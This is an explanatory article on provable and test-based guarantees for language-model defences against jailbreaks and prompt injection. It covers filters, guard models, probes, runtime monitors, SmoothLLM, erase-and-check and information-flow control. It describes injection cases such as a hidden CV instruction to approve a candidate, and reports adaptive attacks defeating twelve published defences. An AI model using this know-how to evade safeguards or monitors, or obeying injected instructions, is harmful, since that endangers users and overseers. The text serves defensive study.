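# Provable guarantees for language-model defences against unseen attacks, and how those guarantees combine

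## What an inference-time defence is and how attacks test it

An inference-time defence acts while a trained language model is in use, such as a filter on the input text or a check on the model's proposed actions. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, distinguishes these from training-time defences, which alter the model itself. Developers use both. Inference-time defences appeal to anyone who wants a proof because they can be small pieces of ordinary code around a very large network, and such code is much easier to reason about than the network.

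Most of the evidence for inference-time defences comes from running known attacks and counting how many get through. A guarantee about attacks that nobody has tried needs a different kind of evidence.

### Tokens, prompts, tools and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rare words, and punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

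The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. The developer usually supplies the first part, the system prompt, which describes in plain language what the application is for and how the model should behave. The user's message follows, often with documents or web pages that the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where engineers can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token, regardless of who wrote the previous ones.

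A tool call is model output in an agreed format that the surrounding software treats as a request to act, such as by searching the web, sending an email or running a program. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance by calling a function) and puts the result into the next prompt. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

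### One request through a defended system

Suppose an office worker types, "Read the invoice on this supplier's web page and email the total to my manager." A well-defended system puts the request through several checks before sending any email.

An input filter checks the prompt first. The crudest filters look for forbidden phrases, or measure how improbable the text is as ordinary language and block gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested the second kind on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The filter cut the success rate of one attack that relies on unreadable strings from 82% to 2%, but the success rate of another attack, which uses fluent prose, stayed at 64%.

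A guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as allowed or not, does better with fluent text. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used example. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes one design. The guard model receives the user's query and writes a short assessment, from which an ordinary program extracts a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and a risk category, all before the protected model sees the query. A guard model can block a request whose wording reveals its purpose, but it is also a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it as they would the protected model. The guard model correctly allows the invoice request, but it cannot yet inspect the supplier's web page, which has not arrived.

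Next the model reads the prompt and begins to write. At this point an activation probe can act. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each token, and a probe is a very small classifier that takes them as input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the basic version, which Anthropic's researchers trained to spot harmful exchanges:

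$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation, since the model has already computed the activations. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that the probe fits only one model's internals. It cannot screen a prompt before that model reads it, and a company that rents a model without access to its internals cannot use it.

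The output check runs after the model has written its answer, or during the writing, when it can stop the answer midway. It can block or edit an answer that breaks the developer's policy even when the prompt looked harmless. But some answers also look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers alone, and paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, attackers found 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. This comparison is uncertain because two is a small count and the systems protected different Claude models, though the team argues that the change of model made little difference. In their final design, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier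 stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them.

By this point the agent has fetched the supplier's page and added its text to the prompt, and the model has produced a call to the email tool. The last checkpoint is the tool-call check. Its strictest form is a runtime monitor, which is trusted code that allows or denies each tool call or read that an agent requests. The monitor might allow the email only if the recipient's address is on a list of colleagues.

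*AgentTrust* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt that a guard model could do a runtime monitor's job as well. A guard model's verdict on a command that wipes a whole disk depends on the words around the command, when what matters is that nobody can undo it. Natanzi and Tang recommend letting the model propose a database query and having ordinary code decide whether the query runs. A runtime monitor cannot stop a harmful paragraph from appearing on the user's screen, because no tool call takes place.

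Commercial products now cover most of this route. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, lists a configurable filtering layer from Amazon and a toolkit from OpenAI with separate checks for inputs, outputs and tools. But one can't tell much from a product's label about what could be proved about it. *guardscope* (2026), which examines what actions such controls check, describes two systems, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent. GuardAgent turns a safety request into code that checks an agent's actions, while ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and evaluates sequences of actions against them. If a language model writes the rules, one can prove that the code enforces them without knowing whether they are the right rules.

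### Rewriting and voting

Two further families of defence change the prompt instead of judging it. A rewriting defence paraphrases the prompt, or splits it into different tokens, before the model reads it. This is meant to defeat attacks that depend on exact wording. NIST warns that rewriting can be expensive and make the model's answers worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced the average success rate of 13 attacks from 61.2% to 37.9%.

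SmoothLLM, the best-known defence that votes over perturbed copies, makes several copies of the prompt, alters each at random, runs the model once on each copy and combines the results. In the same tests, attacks still succeeded 43.5% of the time on average, though the success rate of the attack with unreadable strings fell from 82% to 26%. The method is interesting mainly because the defender chooses the randomness, and therefore knows its exact distribution and can calculate how far a few changed characters could shift the vote. The same calculation for a language model's paraphrase would require first knowing how the paraphraser responds to those changes.

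### Who the attacker is

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters here because defences against the two attacks need different guarantees.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the defence protects the developer's policy and, through it, the people whom the output might harm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a jailbreak as a request whose objective $o_0$ lies outside the set $\mathbf{O}$ of objectives the agent may ever pursue ($o_0 \notin \mathbf{O}$).

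A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that a model reads, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. The attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter asked for nothing improper. In the invoice example, the attacker would be whoever can edit the supplier's page, and the defence would have to protect the office worker's mailbox and files.

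An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and be an attack only because of its source. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the source of the request to distinguish jailbreaks, which come from an authenticated user, from injections through outside content, which do not. A guard model that is given only the words "forward this to the accountant" cannot tell whether an authenticated user sent them.

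Researchers define prompt injection differently. Many include "direct" prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, defines injection by how it works and not by who does it, so a user who extracts a confidential system prompt has carried out an injection. The narrower sense, with a third party as the attacker, is more useful for writing guarantees because it fixes what the attacker controls. That attacker writes the web page but cannot change the user's message, whereas a jailbreaker writes the whole message.

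### Scoring a defence

The standard score is the attack success rate. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, write it as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $S_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula is simple, but two choices hide in it. One is what to count. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% of attempts and 100% of requests. The other is who decides that an attempt succeeded, which is usually another language model. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack scored 40% or more against some defences although many of the "successful" answers were fiction or merely repeated the question.

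A defence with a low attack success rate is useful only if it also blocks few harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers measure these blocked harmless requests, called false refusals, on real traffic or with benchmarks such as XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words in them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its defence raised refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from the Claude service, or 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer chain flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic produced both figures itself, and neither is strictly a rate of false refusals, because some of the blocked requests may have been harmful.

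The choice of attacks is the most important part of testing a defence. An unseen attack is one that nobody used in designing, training or tuning the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence it faces. These properties are separate. An old trick that the developer never came across is unseen without being adaptive, and an adaptive attack stops being unseen once the developer trains against it. Attackers also differ in how much they know. Some have the model's parameters, while others can only send many queries and learn from the replies.

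The 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* evaluation used held-out jailbreaks, including some with new strategies and some designed to target classifier-guarded systems. Holding out attacks is good practice, but it still tests a defence only against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Cunningham and colleagues concede that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.

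### A score and a certificate

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, did best in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, stopping all 13 attacks on all 50 harmful instructions. Another method, erase-and-check, let through 23.1% on average and had a false-refusal rate of 99.6% on XSTest. However, Prompt Guard's result covers only those 13 attacks, which date from 2023 and 2024, on one weak model, whereas erase-and-check was designed to carry a certificate. A certificate is a proved statement that a property holds for every member of a threat set, either always or with a stated probability. The threat set is the set of inputs or actions the attacker is allowed.

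A toy example shows the difference. A filter reads only the first twenty words of a prompt, and it blocks a particular harmful request that is exactly twenty words long. The threat set is that request followed by any further text. The filter provably blocks every member of this set, because its verdict depends only on the first twenty words, which are the same in every member. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can add three tokens in 125 trillion ways, and the proof covers all of them, so no one has to test them.

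A guard model that blocked 98 of 100 known attacks may well be a better defence in practice than the toy filter. The filter's certificate holds only within its threat set, which an attacker can leave by rewording the request or putting a sentence in front of it. The guard model may catch both changes. But its score gives no assurance that it will block the 101st attack, particularly if the attacker has studied the model, and anyone who finds the two attacks that got through can already use them. Much of the difficulty in this field lies in getting certificates for threat sets that real attackers would have trouble leaving.

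Checking tool calls is one way to cover a wide threat set with little effort. For the runtime monitor that lets email go only to a list of colleagues, the threat set can be every text the supplier might put on the page, in any language and of any length, because the proof concerns the monitor's few lines of code and does not involve the model. The proof assumes that the list is correct, that the attacker cannot change it, and that no email can leave by another route. The threat set is only one of the five parts of a full guarantee, and the guaranteed property deserves as much attention. This monitor guarantees only where the email goes, so if the page contains a false total, the manager will still receive it.

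## Writing a defence's guarantee as a claim that can be proved

Nobody can prove or refute the sentence "this filter stops prompt injection", because it leaves open what counts as stopping, which injections it covers and what the attacker may know. A claim that somebody could prove has five parts:

1. The property, $P$, is the condition that the defended system must meet, such as "every email goes to an address on the list".
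2. The threat set, $S(x)$, contains everything the attacker may turn a starting input $x$ into.
3. The attacker's knowledge is whatever the attacker may learn before choosing an attack, such as the defence's code, the model's parameters or the replies to earlier attempts.
4. The strength is either certainty or a failure probability of at most $\delta$.
5. The trusted parts are whatever the proof takes for granted, such as the operating system.

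When the strength is certainty, the claim is

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x),\quad P(D(x')) \text{ holds.}$$

Here $x$ is the input before the attacker changes it, $x'$ is the version the attacker submits, and $D(x')$ is what the defended system does with it. For the monitor that restricts the office worker's email, $x$ is the request together with the supplier's honest page, and $S(x)$ is the set of inputs with the same request and any text on the page. $D(x')$ is the sequence of tool calls that actually run, and $P$ holds if every email they send goes to a listed colleague.

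The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. For a deterministic defence, which always treats the same input in the same way, this omission is harmless because "for every" already includes the best choice any attacker could make. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) grades attackers as black-box (they see only inputs and outputs), grey-box (they know the architecture but not the weights) or white-box (they have full access). A certain guarantee for a deterministic defence holds against all three, so the developer could publish the monitor's code without weakening the guarantee. The attacker's knowledge starts to matter when the defence keeps a secret or draws random numbers.

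Security engineers call the trusted parts the trusted computing base, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as the components and assumptions that an attacker cannot influence. If these parts include a language model, the proof fails, because nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, gives an unusually full list of trusted parts, including the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator when approving an action. It excludes model output and any code that the model generates. Even if all the trusted parts can be relied on, a refusal by the control layer shows only that the layer stopped one action. The agent may have had another way to cause the same effect.

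### Unseen attacks inside and outside the set

A proof over a set of attacks covers every member, including those nobody has written yet. With the toy filter from the first section, an attacker therefore gains nothing by inventing a new ending. A prompt with a sentence added before the request is outside the threat set, so the proof doesn't cover it. The filter might still block that prompt, but we would need another proof or a test to find out.

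If an attacker replaces the filter's code, the proof about $D$ no longer applies, because $D$ is no longer the program that is running. Natanzi and Tang describe two attackers of this kind. One tampers with software packages or tool descriptions before they reach the developer, and the other is an insider who can change the deployment settings. Enlarging $S(x)$ does not help against either of them. Natanzi and Tang instead list defences such as signed software and approval procedures that need more than one person.

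A guarantee therefore stays true however many new attacks people invent, provided that those attacks stay inside the threat set, respect the stated limits on knowledge and leave the trusted parts alone. By contrast, Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that an attack success rate estimates a system's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, so a new family requires a new measurement.

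The literature also uses the word "unforeseen", which is confusingly close. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an adversary foreseen if its threat set $T$ lies within the set $S$ that the defender planned for, and unforeseen if $T$ is strictly larger. An attack can thus be unseen, because nobody has tried it, and still come from a foreseen adversary. Those are the attacks that a certificate covers. Dai and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, measure the risk to a classifier $f$ under any threat set $N$ as

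$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y),$$

which is the average, over inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, of the worst loss $\ell$ that the attacker can cause. If $T$ lies within $S$, then $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$, because the worst case in a smaller set cannot be worse. If $T$ is larger, $L_T(f)$ is at least $L_S(f)$ and may be far above it.

Dai and colleagues prove that the gap is at most $\rho\sigma V$, where $V$ measures how far the classifier's internal features can move, on average, within $T(x)$, and $\rho$ and $\sigma$ cap how sharply the loss and the final layer respond to that movement. A defender cannot compute $V$ for an unknown set, so they assume a function that relates movement within $S$ to movement within $T$. A guarantee can therefore extend outside the planned set, but only with an assumption about the attacks there.

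### Randomised defences and the order of moves

A defence that votes over randomly altered copies can fail through bad luck, so its guarantee needs a probability, and it matters where the probability goes. Let $r$ be the random draw and $D_r$ the defence that results from it. If the attacker must commit to an attack before the draw, the claim is

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x):\quad \Pr_r\left[P(D_r(x'))\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

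If the attacker sees the draw and then chooses, the claim has to be

$$\Pr_r\left[\text{for every } x' \in S(x):\ P(D_r(x'))\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

A randomised defence can be much weaker against an attacker who sees the random draw before choosing an attack. Suppose a filter has 100 rules, and the threat set contains 100 attacks, each caught only by its own rule. To save time, the filter skips one rule, drawn uniformly at random for each prompt. An attacker who chooses before the draw gets through with probability 1%, while one who knows which rule is off can choose the attack that rule would have caught and get through every time.

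Attackers rarely see a draw directly, but they can sometimes infer it from the replies if the defence keeps using the same one. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives an example from the processing of large data streams. An algorithm estimates the squared length of a long vector by multiplying each entry by a random sign (+1 or −1), adding the results and squaring the total. The estimate is right on average for any vector fixed in advance. Take a vector with 1,000 entries, each of them 1 or −1, whose true squared length is 1,000. If the random signs match the signs of the entries, the estimate is 1,000,000. This is extremely unlikely when the vector is fixed first, but inputs that depend on the algorithm's earlier outputs can push the estimate far off. The original theorem is still correct, but it requires the input to be independent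 of the signs, and an attacker who learns from the replies breaks that condition.

One remedy is to draw new random numbers after each input arrives. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) formalises this as a game in which the adversary sees every past draw before choosing its next input, and the algorithm then draws again. Past draws don't help the adversary predict the next one, but each retry gives it another chance at a lucky draw.

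Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor. They let an attacker repeatedly resubmit the same image to a classifier that votes over 100 noisy copies. The classifier's accuracy fell as the attempts mounted, while the accuracy of a version that reused one fixed set of noise stayed steady. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but in their own results another defence, which cleans images with a generative model, kept 88% accuracy under attack with random noise and only 67% with a single fixed pattern.

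A guarantee for a randomised defence must therefore state when the random draw happens and what the attacker can learn about it. It must also state whether $\delta$ applies to one attempt or to a whole campaign, since a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over thousands of attempts.

### Four meanings of "verified"

People call a defence verified, or verifiable, on four different grounds. The most demanding is a sound proof that the property holds for every member of the threat set. A sound method never proves a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one, so it may fail to verify a safe defence.

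A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a small program can confirm each step. This catches errors in the reasoning, but it cannot detect that the wrong property was proved or that the formal description differs from the deployed code. The checking program must also be trusted. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats replacing that program with a tampered copy as a separate threat, and addresses it with signed code and builds that outsiders can reproduce.

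Other defences compute a certificate for each input. The theorem behind the calculation is general, but each certificate covers only the threat set around one prompt, and some prompts receive no certificate. Voting defences also need a minimum number of copies to certify anything. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, calculate that when $N$ copies vote unanimously, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the true majority share is $0.025^{1/N}$. This exceeds one half only when $N$ is at least six, so even a unanimous vote of five copies certifies nothing. Anyone who describes a defence as "certified" in this sense should report how many real prompts receive a certificate.

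The weakest basis for a guarantee is a measured rate, such as 2% of known attacks succeeding. Statistics can turn that rate into a theorem about a distribution of prompts, but not about every prompt in a set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) derives such a bound for a language model that acts as a guard. The bound assumes that future prompts come independently from the same source as the calibration data. A change in the mix of attacks can invalidate it, and it does not cover adaptive attackers, who choose prompts because the guard misses them. The symbol $\delta$ also has a different meaning here. It is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produced a false bound.

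### Why "harmful" does not fit the formula

For the email monitor, $P$ is a rule about tool calls. For a jailbreak defence, $P$ would have to be "the output is not harmful", and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think the problems start with that definition. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first appeared in February 2025, they argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than the older attacks on image classifiers. The older research defined both the allowed changes and the attacker's success exactly. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and would succeed if the classifier gave the wrong label.

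Harmful text has no such definition. Early studies searched the model's replies for set phrases. Researchers now usually ask another language model to decide, which Rando and colleagues call circular. A non-expert human judge cannot reliably tell whether instructions for a bomb would work either. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so that no single answer is harmful. If the output is a program, no algorithm can decide in every case whether running it would do harm.

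What counts as harmful also varies with place and purpose. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) note that a request about alcohol is unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries and ordinary elsewhere, and that journalists need descriptions of violence that a general chatbot may restrict. They tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges made some use of new facts, as explanations of recent slang raised their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. But when the team changed the safety policy, the judges mostly kept applying the boundary they had learned in training. A developer who writes a policy into a guard model's instructions therefore cannot assume that the guard will apply it.

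Replacing the definition with a guard model makes a proof possible. Let $G$ be the guard, and let $P$ be "$G$ has labelled every text that the user sees as safe". A few lines of code can guarantee $P$ for every possible prompt by withholding all other text. This guarantee is nearly worthless on its own, because the attacker now needs only a harmful text that $G$ labels safe. Adding more guards does not solve this problem. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts a response as unsafe when at least two of three guard models flag it. That definition is exact, but it describes the behaviour of three neural networks rather than whether the response is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can also achieve a near-perfect test score by filtering outputs with a model much like the one that scores the test, even though both models miss the same harmful text.

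The threat set is hard to define for a related reason. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack, because the label should change too, so researchers have to limit the threat set to changes that leave the picture a cat. With jailbreaks, the developer wants the forbidden output never to appear, whatever the prompt, so every prompt belongs in the threat set. A defender can choose a smaller set, such as prompts with a short added ending, but attackers can still use prompts outside it.

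Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations. Their argument is strong for jailbreaks but much weaker for prompt injection, which they also include. They concede that an injector often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email, and that researchers can directly measure whether the agent did it. Their remaining objection is that the attacker can write anything, but this is an obstacle only if the proof has to reason about what the attacker wrote.

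Consider the property "no email leaves after an untrusted read". Write a run of the agent as a sequence of events $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The property is then

$$\text{for all } i<j:\quad e_i \text{ is an untrusted read} \;\Rightarrow\; e_j \text{ is not the sending of an email.}$$

A monitor can enforce this by storing one bit that records whether an untrusted read has happened yet. As with the list of colleagues, the proof holds whatever the page contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent planner built on this principle. FIDES labels data by source and refuses consequential tool calls once untrusted data has entered the model's context. The paper lists the parts that must be trusted, which include the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection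 attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, which is a useful check that the code implements the design.

The rule also blocks some legitimate tasks. The office worker's request would fail, because the agent has to read the supplier's page before it can email the total. FIDES recovers some tasks like this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's view and extracting only data of a fixed type, such as a number. Somebody must also decide which sources count as untrusted, and a wrong decision leaves the mailbox exposed even though the proof is still valid. A company can settle these questions for its own systems, whereas nobody has settled what "harmful" means. The example also fits the advice of Rando and colleagues to work on formal, well-defined sub-problems, though they warn that the problem of small changes to images has had an exact definition for a decade and remains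 unsolved.

### "Blocks jailbreaks" as two claims

A vendor might claim that its product blocks jailbreaks. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, two defences from the first section, show what a provable version of that claim might look like.

Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every version of it with up to $d$ tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The share of these prompts that the defence catches is therefore at least the share of the original requests that the filter catches.

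SmoothLLM needs an assumption about the attack, which is that an added ending stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. One can then calculate the probability $a$ that a random alteration breaks the attack on a single copy. With $N$ copies, the probability that the attack fails on at least half of them is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $a = 0.7$, this comes to about 95%.

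| Part | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The defence blocks the prompt | The attack fails on at least half of the altered copies |
| Threat set | A harmful request plus any ending of up to $d$ tokens | A harmful request plus an ending that stops working once $k$ characters change |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, if the filter is deterministic | Everything except the random draw |
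| Strength | At least the filter's detection rate on bare requests | The sum above, for one attempt |
| Trusted parts | The code, and the measured detection rate | The code, the random numbers, and the classifier that decides whether each copy was jailbroken |

The erase-and-check claim does not cover rewording, because a reworded request is a different bare request, which the filter may miss. It also sets no limit on false refusals. The inequality is proved, but the rate it uses is measured on a sample of harmful requests.

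The SmoothLLM claim has a deeper gap, because its threat set depends on how an attack behaves rather than on what the attacker may change. Nobody can check an assumption about the behaviour of an attack that does not exist yet. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds even for known attacks, whose success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces it with a milder assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters change. The evidence comes from two known attack methods, so the value of $\varepsilon$ for an unseen attack is still an assumption.

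Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreaks written in fluent prose on six open models. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. These results do not contradict either defence's theorem, because the prompts had no detachable ending for the defences to remove or disrupt.

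## What testing can establish about attacks nobody has tried

Most defences in use are supported only by a count of failed attacks, not by a theorem like the one for erase-and-check. How much that count guarantees depends on how the tester chose the prompts, and attackers have no reason to choose theirs the same way.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a developer draws 300 attack prompts at random from a large collection, and the defence stops them all. If the defence fails on a share $p$ of the collection, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

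$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such 300-trial tests would have no failures. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

The trials also have to be independent. A developer who writes thirty versions of each of ten requests has 300 prompts too, but different versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the developer has only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26%.

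A failure rate that sounds tiny may still be too high for a service with many users. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%,$$

and with 30,000 attempts it is 95%. After $n$ clean tests, then, the developer cannot rule out a failure rate at which $n$ attempts by an attacker would probably succeed at least once.

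All of this assumes that the attacker draws prompts from the developer's collection. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a test draws prompt $x$, and $A(x)$ the probability that an attacker sends it. If $A(x)$ is never more than $c$ times $Q(x)$, the attacker's success rate is at most $c$ times the failure rate in the test. An attacker who favours some prompts by a factor of five could therefore raise a 1% rate to 5% at most. But an attacker who has found one prompt that works will send only that prompt and succeed every time, even though the developer's 1% is still correct for the collection. If the test had a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing that prompt, $c$ must be at least a billion, and the bound is useless.

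### Calibrating a filter with conformal prediction

Many filters give each prompt a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that the error rate has a proven limit, whatever the filter does internally. To limit the share of attacks that the filter misses, a developer would do the following:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 5%.
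2. Collect $n$ attack prompts that played no part in building the filter.
3. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate $\alpha(n+1)$, round it down to a whole number $k$, and take the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. Block every prompt that scores at or above the threshold.

With 999 calibration attacks and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 50. The proof assumes that these attacks and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new attack's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The filter misses the new attack only if its score is among the lowest 50, which has probability 50/1,000, or 5%.

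The guarantee does not depend on how good the filter is. It holds even for a filter that assigns scores at random, although that filter also blocks about 95% of harmless prompts. Guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes a lot of data, because $k$ is zero when $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, and the filter must then block everything. The 5% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 attacks, the true miss rate for a particular sample will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The misses may also be unevenly spread, so that the filter misses every attack of some rare type.

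An attacker who can query the filter breaks the assumption of exchangeability by rewriting a prompt until its score falls below the threshold. The new score is always among the lowest 50, and the miss rate is 100%. The developer can add the new attacks to the calibration set and lower the threshold, which causes more false refusals, but the attacker can then rewrite prompts to score below the new threshold.

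Calibrating on harmless prompts works better because new attacks do not change what honest users write, though it limits false refusals rather than missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose several of their thresholds in a similar way but did not claim a conformal guarantee. They set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Claude's traffic, these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Claude's users evidently write different things from WildChat's, and here the difference happened to lower the refusal rate.

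### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who choose their inputs. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the team picked the attack method they thought most likely to work and used feedback to keep improving its prompts. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

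| Approach | Defences | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
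| A secret the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

Two of the comparisons are particularly direct. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks that FIDES also used, the reported success rate of fixed attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%, while the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting. Attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PromptGuard, Meta's detector, stopped all 13 known jailbreaks in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Here it faced prompt injections, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but anyone who had relied on the earlier score would have greatly overestimated its protection against these attacks.

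Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. The defence MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls in both runs. An attack made without knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% once the attacker knew the design.

The benchmarks differed, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the twelve. The figures also don't show how expensive the attacks would be in practice. The team deliberately set no tight limit on computing, and the automated attack on the detectors had access to their confidence scores, which a commercial service might hide. However, people with much less feedback broke every defence they tried. On a selected subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants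 together succeeded every time. A developer who runs only an automated attack may therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best case for relying on tests without a proof is Anthropic's work on stopping Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. Language models wrote example prompts and answers for each item. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers on this material.

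The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They estimate that 183 active participants, who knew the system's architecture, spent 4,720 hours on a prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak in the participants' 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

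One reported attack had seemed to succeed until the team found a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably did not count this against the classifier, though a real attacker could have exploited the same error. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

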